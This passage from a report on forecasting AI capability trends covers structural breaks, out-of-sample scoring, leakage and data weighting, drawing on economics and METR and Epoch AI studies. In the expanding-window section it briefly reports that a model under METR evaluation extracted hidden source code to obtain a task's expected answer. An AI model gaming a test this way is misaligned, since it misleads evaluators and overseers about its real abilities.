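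Bauwens and colleagues describe the average advantage of break models as statistically insignificant, but their test is hard to interpret because it divides the average difference by the standard deviation across series instead of by the standard error of the average. In their worked example, an average of 1.34% and a standard deviation of 1.69% over 39 series give a ratio of 0.8. Dividing by the standard error would give about 5. That would overstate the evidence, because economic series move together and the 39 are not independent, but the ratio of 0.8 is little help in judging whether the advantage is real.

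The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored the whole forecast distribution by the probability density it had assigned to the actual outcome. Models without breaks then scored best in roughly 80% of the quarterly series. In the monthly series, they scored best in 95% of cases for forecasts one month ahead and in all cases for forecasts a year ahead. Many of these were simple models estimated on a moving window, which adapt to change by dropping old data. Bauwens and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to the spread of the forecast distributions. A break model can therefore improve the central forecast slightly and still give less accurate probabilities for the range of outcomes.

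In *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, a review of this literature, Giacomini and Rossi (2014) conclude that detecting a break and then modelling it does not forecast well in practice, because break dates are imprecise and few data are left after the break for estimating the new parameters. But they cite a study by D'Agostino and colleagues in which a model of inflation, unemployment and interest rates forecast better when both its coefficients and the size of its shocks could vary over time.

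The same two economists had earlier studied forecast breakdowns, in which a model's errors on new data are larger than its fit to the old data implied. According to Boot and Pick, that work found that breaks were a major cause of breakdowns in forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. Breaks can therefore make forecasts much less accurate, even though modelling them often helps little.

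### Forecasts of technology costs

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the largest test on technology costs and covers 53 technologies. Many of its data series have only 15 or 20 points, about as many as a series of frontier AI records. Farmer and Lafond tested their method with hindcasts, which are out-of-sample forecasts made from past dates.

They started from Moore's law in its general form, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Forecasters usually fit this as a straight line through log cost against time, with independent scatter around the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

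y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is that year's shock. A year when cost falls more than average lowers the starting point for all later years, whereas in a straight-line model the shock would affect only that year. The forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated average change to the latest value of y. Farmer and Lafond found this method more accurate on average than fitting a straight line over time, especially over short horizons.

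Errors grow quickly with the horizon in such a series. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, then τ future shocks contribute τ·K² to the variance of the error. An average estimated from m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Together,

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The next table compares this with a straight line whose scatter has standard deviation σ. Both forecasts use 16 observations, so m is 15.

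| Steps ahead | Typical error, straight line with independent scatter | Typical error, random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13σ | 1.03K |
| 5 | 1.23σ | 2.58K |
| 10 | 1.40σ | 4.08K |
| 15 | 1.60σ | 5.48K |

As the forecast horizon lengthens from one step to ten, the typical error grows by about a quarter if shocks fade at once and fourfold if they accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that a formula of this kind described the hindcast errors well enough to put all the technologies and horizons on one distribution. To match the observed errors, they also had to allow for shocks that tend to resemble the previous year's.

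*Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites a different description of error growth, in which the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly with the horizon, typically by 2.5% a year, so the error itself grows at an increasing rate. The two descriptions differ in exact shape, but both imply much wider errors at long horizons than the straight-line formula does.

Farmer and Lafond gave each technology its own constant rate of improvement. They saw several clear breaks in the data but did not model them. Their hindcast errors include the effects of those breaks, and they conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. They also note that long-run studies of computers found improvement faster than exponential, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

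A forecaster can allow for breaks without testing for them, by basing the error bars on the errors of past forecasts, which already include the effects of breaks. For solar modules, this approach gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

Cost forecasters face a choice similar to the one between date and compute. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, relates cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law relates it to time. Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy and colleagues tested both in 2013 on very similar data and found them roughly tied for first place. One would expect a near tie if production mostly grew at a steady rate, just as compute and date are hard to tell apart while compute grows steadily.

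### What carries over to AI trends

Most of the economic forecasts are for one step ahead, where noise makes up much of the error, but an AI forecaster may want to predict twelve steps ahead. Suppose the slope in the earlier series of 16 models changed by 0.5σ per step after the tenth. Compared with adding a hinge, ignoring the change raises the expected squared error by 1.4σ² one step ahead and by 18.5σ² twelve steps ahead. If the slope never changed, adding a hinge raises the error by 0.36σ² and 4.8σ², respectively. Either mistake adds about 13.5 times as much error at twelve steps as at one. The small gains in economics are therefore a poor guide to how much a break could matter in a long extrapolation.

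Results from other fields are a better guide to how hard it is to improve forecasts by using a break with few observations after it, and AI forecasters have even less data to work with. Boot and Pick required at least 18 observations on each side of a break, and Pesaran and Timmermann's large gains came with at least 25 after it. Epoch AI's study of acceleration had only 17 ECI records in total.

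The technology results raise a further problem because the hinge calculations assume independent scatter around the trend. If some advances in AI are permanent shifts that later models build on, shocks accumulate, and a few large ones can look like a change in trend in a test on the level of performance. The forecaster should then test the average step between models instead. The steps have no trend, so Boot and Pick's formula for a shift in an average applies. With 15 steps, six of them after a known break date, the average step must change by more than 0.53K before dropping the earlier steps improves the forecast. If models arrive quarterly and K is 1.5 ECI points, that is a change of 3.2 points a year, more than twice the 1.4 points at which the hinge broke even with independent scatter of the same size.

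Short series rarely show whether shocks are permanent. Farmer and Lafond found most of their own series much too short for the usual tests of this, so they pooled 53 technologies. AI has only one frontier, and although a forecaster can look at several benchmarks, the same models set the records on many of them, so errors across benchmarks are related. Measurement error in the scores makes permanent shocks harder still to identify, because it fades from one model to the next even if real advances accumulate.

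On this evidence, a reasonable default is to refit the trend on all the data after each release, and to drop the early models only if the estimated change is large. A modest acceleration that barely passes a 5% test resembles the many economic breaks that were not worth acting on. TasteVal's compute multiplier is a stronger candidate for dropping early models, since its doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, dropping the data from before a break improved forecasts when the coefficients changed by a large amount relative to the noise.

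## Scoring a trend on models released later

A forecaster can test whether allowing for a break would have improved forecasts of AI progress by picking an earlier date, fitting each candidate trend to the data available then, and comparing the forecasts with the models released afterwards. Repeating this at several dates gives each trend a record of errors. For frontier AI, that record is short, and later information can easily leak into the earlier forecasts.

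### An expanding-window evaluation, step by step

In an expanding-window evaluation, the forecaster refits each trend at successive cutoff dates, using all the data up to each date, and scores each fit on later data. The forecaster should choose most of the set-up before fitting any trends, because trying several set-ups and reporting only the best one misleads readers in the same way as searching for a break date without correcting for the search.

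1. Choose the measure and its scale, and decide whether the target is the next record or the best score on a given date.
2. Choose the origins, such as the day after each record. Start once there are enough data to fit the most complicated trend.
3. Choose the forecast horizons and name one of them as the main one.
4. Choose the loss, such as squared error in ECI points.
5. List the rival trends and add two simple benchmarks. One repeats the last value, and the other adds average past growth to it.
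6. At each origin, refit every trend using only data from before that date, and save the forecasts.
7. Average the losses at each horizon across the origins.

The forecaster also needs a rule for disputed outcomes. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A forecaster who decides how to count such runs after seeing the forecasts can choose the rule that favours their preferred trend.

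Suppose eight frontier models, released one per quarter, score 100, 103, 104, 108, 109, 113, 118 and 121. A forecaster predicts scores two releases ahead from three forecast origins.

| Origin | Outcome | Straight line | Last value | Last value plus average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After model 4 | 113 | 112.5 | 108 | 113.3 |
| After model 5 | 118 | 114.0 | 109 | 113.5 |
| After model 6 | 121 | 117.4 | 113 | 118.2 |
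| Square root of MSFE | | 3.1 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

A forecast that repeats the last value is easy to beat when scores keep rising. The second benchmark, the random walk with drift from the research on technology costs, is much harder to beat, and here the fitted line only ties with it. If a hinge or a curve can't beat it either, the extra modelling has not improved the forecast.

### Knowing the compute or forecasting it

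A trend in performance against compute needs a compute figure for every model it predicts. The forecaster can use the compute that developers actually spent, which tests only the relation between compute and performance. Anyone forecasting the real future has to predict the compute as well. The total error then has two parts:

total error = (outcome − line at actual compute) + (line at actual compute − line at predicted compute)

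Suppose the trend line gives a score of 140 at 10^25 FLOP and rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster expects the next frontier model to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP and predicts a score of 154. The developer uses only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, where the line gives 146, and the model scores 152. The forecast was only 2 points too high because two larger errors offset each other. The line was 6 points too low for the compute used, and overestimating the compute added 8 points to the forecast.

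A large error in predicting performance from a model's actual training compute suggests that the relation between compute and performance has changed, for example because of better algorithms. If that error is small but the total error is large, most of the error came from the compute forecast. When a trend is fitted to performance against date, its errors combine the two causes.

Which forecasts are possible often depends on what data is available. For their final forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted chatbot ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings. This method had come second in their tests on later models, but they used it because almost all public frontier models had a rating, while some lacked benchmark scores.

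### Compute limits tested on the next generation of models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests forecasts that are given the actual compute. It sorts thousands of open-weight models into four periods: up to June 2024, then each quarter through March 2025. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-curve of score against the logarithm of pre-training compute, placed so that 98% of models should fall below it. It then checks the curve on the next period's models, but only within the range of compute that both periods share, so it doesn't test extrapolation to larger training runs.

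The share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four benchmarks: BBH (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, too many later models scored above the curve, mainly in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

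An error of 2 points can be more serious than it sounds. If 96% of models fall below the curve instead of the intended 98%, twice as many as intended have beaten it. If the curve is too high, the error cannot exceed 2 points, however far off the curve is, because at most 100% of models can fall below it. The paper also reports a loss that does penalise curves for being far too high, and that loss was stable on the same four benchmarks.

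The next table compares the S-curve with three alternatives, averaged over all six benchmarks. The errors are in percentage points.

| Type of limit | Average coverage error, fitted period | Average coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 |
| Separate level for each range of compute | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| One level for all models | 4.12 | 3.60 |

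Knowing a model's compute clearly helps, but among the three limits that use compute, the one with the smallest error on the fitted data had the largest error on later models.

Many of these later models were new versions of old base models. Llama 3 8B, for instance, was the base of 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. For such models, the test shows whether developers had improved post-training, but not whether newer pre-training methods get more out of the same compute.

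A further check covered about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that the leaderboard had left out. The earlier curves mostly stayed above the best scores. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the limit had risen chiefly for models with the most compute. A forecaster could therefore have reused a compute curve for science questions from one quarter to the next, but would have needed to keep refitting the mathematics curve.

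Progress looks faster when the number of parameters is held fixed instead. The paper estimates that the score a 13-billion-parameter model can reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the whole period, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro is compatible with a stable compute curve, because developers can use more compute on a model of the same size by training it on more data.

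### Testing the difference between two forecasts

Diebold and Mariano's test uses the loss difference, which is one forecast's squared error minus the other's at each origin. The null hypothesis is that this difference is zero on average. The test statistic is

DM = average loss difference / standard error of that average

In large samples, a DM statistic beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. In the eight-model example, the loss differences between the line and the harder benchmark are 0.1, −4.3 and 5.5. They average 0.5 with a standard error of 2.8, so DM is about 0.2, which is no reason to prefer either forecast.

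That calculation wrongly treats the three differences as independent. Two six-month forecasts made one month apart overlap by five months, so one surprising release can make both inaccurate. The standard error should include the covariances between neighbouring loss differences, but a dozen origins are too few to estimate them well. Leaving them out usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

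The forecasts cover few separate windows, so they provide little evidence for preferring one trend over another. The 22 months from June 2024 to April 2026 contain three full six-month windows. If two trends were equally accurate and the windows were independent, one of them would forecast more accurately in all three 25% of the time. The probability of such a streak falls below 5% only with six windows, or three years of forecasts.

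The usual critical values can also be wrong when one trend contains the other, as a hinge contains a straight line, because if the slope never changed, the two forecasts become almost identical as data accumulate. Rossi distinguishes between whether a model would forecast better if its true parameters were known and whether it forecasts better with parameters estimated from the available data. The second question matters for choosing a trend to extend, but the standard test for it assumes that every fit uses a limited number of past observations, while an expanding window keeps adding more.

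Two forecasts can also have similar average errors even if which one is better changes over time. In one of Rossi's examples, a forecast of no change in the pound–dollar exchange rate had an MSFE of 0.0245, and a model based on interest rates had an MSFE of 0.0249, but the interest-rate model had been better in the mid-1980s and not afterwards. In AI, a single trend line might similarly forecast better than an alternative until the first reasoning models and worse after them.

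Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test checks for such periods. It computes a DM statistic in each moving window of consecutive forecasts and compares the largest one with a critical value that accounts for testing many windows. If each window covers 30% of the forecasts, the 5% critical value is about 3.0. Their test for a single large reversal checks for a date when the average loss difference changed.

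With 12 origins, a 30% window holds about four forecasts, which usually overlap. Four forecasts give a very poor estimate of the standard error, and the published critical values assume large samples. A plot of the loss difference at each origin is more informative because it shows whether a trend was more accurate at most origins or leads only because of one release that several overlapping forecasts missed.

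### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a simulated forecast uses information that nobody had at the origin. It usually makes the forecast look more accurate than a real one would have been.

An index such as ECI can leak later information into a forecast test because new benchmark results can change the scores of older models. Economists have the same problem with revised statistics. Rossi notes that a figure for US output in December 2000 may differ depending on whether it was retrieved that month or a year later, and that a fair test uses the version available when the forecast was made. AI forecasters who have not saved old editions of the index can discard every result published after the forecast origin and estimate the index again.

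Using a later model to set the ECI scale is harmless by comparison. Setting GPT-5 at 150 shifts and stretches all scores together, so it doesn't change which trend has the smaller error.

Ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out random observations, also leaks future information when used on a trend, because the fit then includes models released after those it predicts. It is suitable for other questions, such as how to measure an AI system's time horizon. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian used it to show that revised time horizons better predicted held-out task results, but this does not test how fast horizons will grow.

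The choice of benchmarks can also leak information from the later period. Researchers drop benchmarks that nearly every model passes and favour those on which scores are still rising, so a series assembled today tends to show continued progress. The measured trend also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An index that gave such tasks more weight might show slower progress.

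The hardest leakage to remove is the forecaster's own knowledge of later scores. Someone who has seen scores bend in 2024 would naturally consider a trend that bends then, but a forecaster in June 2024 had little reason to propose one. Refitting the parameters at each forecast origin does not solve this, because the forecaster chose the shape of the trend using later data. The only complete protection is to write down the trend before the models used to score it are released.

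### Epoch AI's comparison of eight trends

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trends on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2. In the table, t is the time in years since a measure's first observation.

| Trend | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
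| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break, whichever BIC prefers |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI evaluated the trends with expanding windows. The first origin was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. These dates left each trend at least four or five data points. At every origin, Epoch AI calculated the root mean squared error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen in advance to use six months as the main forecast horizon.

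It repeated the comparison on the four versions of the data described earlier, from record-setting models to daily scores. For the versions based on individual releases, it averaged the errors both by release and by day, so a burst of releases would not dominate the result.

The reasoning split did best on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted.

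Of the eight, the piecewise line is the closest to letting a break test choose the trend, and it did not rank first on any measure. This fits the earlier result that a break is less useful for forecasting when its date is unknown, since the reasoning split relies on a known cause instead of a search for the break date.

However, the comparison gives the reasoning split an unfair advantage. No reasoning model existed at the earliest origins for ECI and time horizons, so nobody could have fitted the second line then, and few people would have thought to propose it. Using the split also requires knowing whether each future model will be a reasoning model. This matters little now that leading models generally reason, but it would have been hard to predict in early 2024. Epoch AI also describes refitting the trends at each origin but does not mention re-estimating the indices.

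Epoch AI checked its ranking by leaving out one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in the daily versions. It included a trend in the "best-performing" set if the trend beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, beating it in one trial is enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique "rather than a formal statistical test".

Leaving out one observation at a time probably understates the uncertainty, because every trial uses nearly the same data. With 18 independent observations, the averages from these trials vary only about a quarter as much as averages of entirely new samples would. A trend can therefore score best in every trial by chance.

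For the three measures on which the split performed best, the study is good evidence against extending a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. It is weak evidence about which faster trend to use. The smooth curves could not represent a slowdown, because Epoch AI restricted them all to constant or accelerating growth.

### A sigmoid that fitted best and then missed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, consider a trend that levels off. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025:

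h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The δs set the curve's timing and steepness, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated that the curve had already passed this point, on 6 June 2025.

On the data used for fitting, the sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 (a typical error of about 5 minutes) and METR's exponential trend had 340 (about 18 minutes). But a sigmoid with a very high ceiling and a distant inflection point is practically an exponential. If both curves minimise the same loss, the best sigmoid will therefore fit at least as well as the best exponential, whatever the true trend.

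Ge and colleagues ranked the curves by squared error in minutes. The sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error, whereas METR's trend was fitted to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 50% error on a 4-minute horizon adds 4 to the sum of squares, and a 50% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 6,400. The last few models therefore largely determine the sigmoid.

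Another curve in the paper shows how much the fitting method matters. It multiplies an exponential for base models by a second exponential term for reasoning. Setting the second term close to zero gives nearly the same curve as METR's, so the error could have been about 340. The actual error was 2,875, because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to success on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons.

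Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is in-sample and unfair to some of the curves. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. The sigmoid still implies a ceiling that can be checked against models released later.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve's inflection point falls between the two releases, when the curve was at about 100 minutes, so its ceiling is about twice that, or 200 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is more than 50% above the ceiling. METR had enlarged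 its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in the meantime, so the horizons are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A second model in the paper multiplies two sigmoids, one for base models and one for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off later, so Opus 4.6 does not refute it. In November, METR found continued exponential growth on some capabilities, which counts against an early plateau. METR's new tasks complicate this test, though, because they include far longer and more open-ended ones.

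### Forecasts made before the outcome

Cotra's forecast avoids leakage because she published it before the results came in. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

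That result rules out the sigmoid's 200-minute ceiling but not the long-run trend. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend implied a horizon of about 6.5 hours for a model released two and a half months after the five-hour one. The estimate of 12 hours is nearly double that, but its 95% interval includes 6.5 hours.

Researchers can also use new models to test an estimated break in a trend. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. According to Infobae, METR's later figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. One would expect the first estimate to shrink as models were added if it had been mostly luck. A stricter test would extend the trend line behind the 1.7 figure and score it on the new models without refitting. Outsiders can't do this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at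 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A trend can accurately predict later values of the measure it was fitted to and still mispredict the outcome a forecaster cares about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with the length of research task that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% reliability. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. METR's trend could still hold on METR's own tasks, so anyone using it to predict real research work should score it on that work.

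## Choosing the data window and stating the uncertainty

After running the stability test and scoring the out-of-sample forecasts, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the old data. If a change has a known cause and date and its estimated size is several standard errors from zero, the natural choice is to put a hinge in the trend at that date or fit a new trend to only the later data. If a test with good power finds no change, the natural choice is to use the full sample. Most frontier AI series fall between these cases, and a forecast that keeps the old data but gives them less weight is then often more accurate than either extreme. Out-of-sample scores from only two or three separate periods should rarely determine the choice.

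### Six ways to extend one series

Suppose T models appear at equal intervals, y is the score, and the target is h steps after the last model. Hats mark estimates.

| Method | Forecast | Case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | â + b̂·(T + h), fitted to all models | Lowest variance if the line never changed |
| Post-break sample | The same formula, fitted only to models after the break | No bias from the old regime, even if the scores also jumped |
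| Hinge | Full-sample line plus a term d̂·(T + h − τ) for the change in slope at τ | No bias if the slope changed without a jump, and less variance than a fresh start |
| Down-weighting | The line that minimises Σ γ^(T−t)·(y − a − b·t)², with γ below 1 | Needs no break date and suits gradual change |
| Averaging across windows | The mean of forecasts from lines that start at different models | Needs no break date and spreads the risk of a bad window |
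| Latest score | Last score plus b̂·h | Suits advances that later models build on |

With γ = 0.9, each model gets 10% less weight than the next newer one, so the oldest of 16 gets about a fifth of the newest one's weight. When averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, Pesaran and Timmermann advise that the shortest window hold at least two or three times as many observations as there are parameters, which is four to six models for a straight line.

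The next table gives the expected squared error of all six methods on the earlier series of 16 models, where the slope may change after the tenth model and the forecast target is four steps past the last. These errors include the new model's own scatter. The window average uses the 11 windows that end at the last model and contain at least six models. The hinge and the post-break line use the correct break date.

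| Method | No change | Change of 0.228σ per step | Change of 0.5σ per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 1.45σ² | 2.52σ² | 6.61σ² |
| Post-break sample | 3.58σ² | 3.58σ² | 3.58σ² |
| Hinge | 2.52σ² | 2.52σ² | 2.52σ² |
| Down-weighting, γ = 0.9 | 1.51σ² | 2.14σ² | 4.54σ² |
| Averaging across windows | 1.73σ² | 1.99σ² | 2.99σ² |
| Latest score, full-sample slope | 2.22σ² | 2.56σ² | 3.86σ² |

The window average does better than both the single line and the hinge when the slope changes by between 0.13σ and 0.40σ per step. With quarterly releases and a scatter of 1.5 points, that is a change of 0.8 to 2.4 points a year, which a stability test usually fails to detect. The example somewhat overstates the average's advantage, because its shortest window happens to contain exactly the six models from after the change. If the slope had changed after the thirteenth model, every window would have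 included models from before the change.

Simulations by Pesaran and Timmermann support the same conclusion. After a small change in a coefficient, an equal-weighted average of forecasts from different windows did particularly well, even though it ignored the break date. After a larger change, testing for a break first worked better, because the test could locate the break accurately. They also used estimates of the break's size and date to choose how many pre-break observations to keep. This generally did slightly worse than dropping all the pre-break data, because both estimates were poor.

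Another option is to choose the single window that forecast the most recent observations best. Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last quarter of the sample for this. A quarter of 16 models is four, so one unusual release could decide the window.

### How much less should old data count?

The best data window depends on whether the parameters drift or jump. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the best weights for past observations in both cases. Its simplest results concern an average level, so someone forecasting AI progress can apply them to the gain from one model to the next if the noise in those gains is independent.

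If the average drifts by a random amount each period, the best weights decline roughly exponentially, and γ satisfies

(1 − γ)/√γ = δ

where δ is the typical size of the drift divided by the typical size of the noise. A δ of 0.1 gives γ = 0.90, and a δ of 0.5 gives γ = 0.61, which puts about 39% of the weight on the latest observation. As δ grows, the weight on that observation approaches 100%.

If the average jumps once at a known date, the best weights take only two values. Each observation after the break should count

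1 + n₁·λ²

times as much as one before it, where n₁ is the number of earlier observations and λ is the jump divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Take 15 gains, nine of them before a jump of one standard deviation. Each later gain should then count ten times as much as an earlier one. For predicting the next gain, the expected squared error is 1.43 times the noise variance with equal weights, 1.17 with the later gains alone and 1.14 with the best weights.

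Data from before a break help more when very few observations follow it. For 100 observations with a jump of half a standard deviation five periods before the end, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich calculate that the best weights cut the expected squared error by 10% compared with equal weights, while dropping the earlier data cuts it by only 3%. When the jump is two standard deviations, both methods cut the error by 74%. Exponential weights with γ = 0.95 cut it by only 13%, so smooth down-weighting is a poor substitute for either method when the break is large and its date is well established.

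These figures assume that the forecaster knows the break's date and size. The date generally matters more. In their analysis of a change in a slope coefficient, the effect of an uncertain date on the best weights shrinks as 1/T, while that of an uncertain size shrinks as 1/T². They therefore also derive robust weights, which average the best weights over all possible dates. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, also keep every observation and give each regime its own weight. They report smaller errors in simulations than with a single window.

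### Starting from the line or from the latest model

A fitted line rarely passes through the latest score. If the newest model is 3 points above the line and the trend rises 14 points a year, extrapolating from that model's score instead of the line makes the predicted date of every future milestone about two and a half months earlier.

Whether a forecast should start from the fitted trend line or the latest score depends on whether deviations from the trend last. In the 16-model series with a stable slope, starting from the latest score raises the expected squared error from 1.45σ² to 2.22σ² if the scatter is independent, because the forecast carries forward the latest model's random deviation. If every shock is permanent, with standard deviation K, the same choice lowers the error from 7.3K² to 5.2K². Short series seldom show which case applies, so reporting both forecasts or starting halfway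 between the two points is reasonable. Starting from a record-setting model calls for some extra caution, since such models tend to have been lucky.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, notes that distant forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors in the horizon. For example, a 128-fold increase takes seven doublings, or 49 months at seven months each. Overestimating today's horizon by a factor of two makes the forecast date seven months earlier, while using a doubling time of four months instead of seven makes it 21 months earlier.

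Whitfill and colleagues mix the two starting points in their compute projections. Their continued trend starts from the fitted line, and their path based on OpenAI's plans starts from the last data point, so the two differ in level from 2025 to 2027 even though they grow at similar rates. This doesn't affect their horizon forecast, which uses only the growth rates, but it would affect a forecast that calculates performance from the level of compute.

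### Boot and Pick's combination

Instead of choosing between the full-sample and post-break forecasts, the forecaster can average them. Let k be the weight on the post-break forecast, B² the squared bias of the full-sample forecast, and E the extra variance of the post-break forecast. With independent errors of equal variance,

expected squared error = noise + full-sample variance + (1 − k)²·B² + k²·E

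This is lowest when k = B²/(B² + E), or ζ/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the standardized break size B²/E from the earlier discussion of forecast error. Nobody knows ζ, so Boot and Pick replace it with their test statistic W:

combined forecast = [1/(1 + W)] × full-sample forecast + [W/(1 + W)] × post-break forecast

Suppose the full-sample forecast is 150 and the post-break forecast is 158.

| W | Weight on full sample | Weight on post-break sample | Combined forecast |
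|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 154.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 156.4 |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 157.2 |

The same formula works for a hinge at a known date if the hinge forecast replaces the post-break forecast and W = (d̂/SE)². The three rows then correspond to estimated slope changes of one, two and three standard errors.

Boot and Pick warn that the formula gives the post-break forecast too much weight if it ignores uncertainty about the break date. One reason is that a search picks the date with the largest W. If the parameters never changed and the forecaster fixed the date in advance, W would exceed 2.71 in 10% of large samples, and the post-break forecast would get at least 73% of the weight in those samples. With a search over the middle 70% of the sample, the 10% threshold rises to 7.17 and the minimum weight to 88%. The second reason is that a wrong date makes the post-break forecast less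 accurate, and E leaves out this loss.

Even with a known date, W averages about ζ + 1, so a stable series typically gets a substantial post-break weight.

As a result, the combination beats the full-sample forecast only when the break is fairly large. For a break halfway through the sample at an unknown date, √ζ must exceed 1.75, slightly less than the 1.95 required for the post-break forecast. The combination beats the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates, except large breaks near the end of the sample. For a forecaster who has decided to act on an uncertain break, combining the forecasts is therefore usually better than discarding the old data.

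A forecaster can reduce the problem by making a forecast for each plausible break date and one for a single line with no break, then averaging them according to how well each fits. If the errors are normal and the dates are considered equally likely beforehand, each date's weight is proportional to RSS^(−n/2), where RSS is the residual sum of squares and n is the number of models. With 16 models, a date whose RSS is 10% higher than another's gets a little under half the other's weight. The single line needs its own prior probability, and BIC can roughly adjust for its having fewer parameters.

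### An interval for an unchanged future

The 16-model series used earlier has quarterly releases, a scatter of 1.5 points and a hinge at a known date. For a forecast one year ahead, a 95% interval that allows only for scatter around the trend is ±2.9 points. Adding the error in the fitted line and hinge widens it to ±4.7. If the forecaster estimates the scatter from the residuals, which have 13 degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.16 and the interval widens to ±5.1.

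An uncertain break date adds the spread between the forecasts that different dates imply:

total variance = average variance at a given date + variance of the forecasts across dates

Suppose three dates give forecasts of 156, 158 and 162, with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. Their weighted average is 158.5, and their variance is 4.75. Each forecast also has its own error variance of about 5.7, so the total variance is 10.4 and the typical error grows from 2.4 to 3.2 points. Bootstrapping, with the date selected again in each simulated history, measures the same uncertainty without setting weights by hand.

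The forecaster should then compare this interval with the errors from the out-of-sample test. If earlier forecasts the same distance ahead missed by much more than the formula implies, the interval is too narrow, whatever the cause.

### A break before the target date

A stability test uses only data available at the forecast origin, so it cannot rule out a change in the trend next year. The forecast's stated uncertainty needs to allow for such a change even if the trend has passed every test.

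Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, build this allowance into the forecast. They treat each regime's parameters as draws from a common distribution, which they estimate from past regimes. If the chance of staying in the current regime is q each period, the chance that it lasts j more periods and then ends is

q^j × (1 − q)

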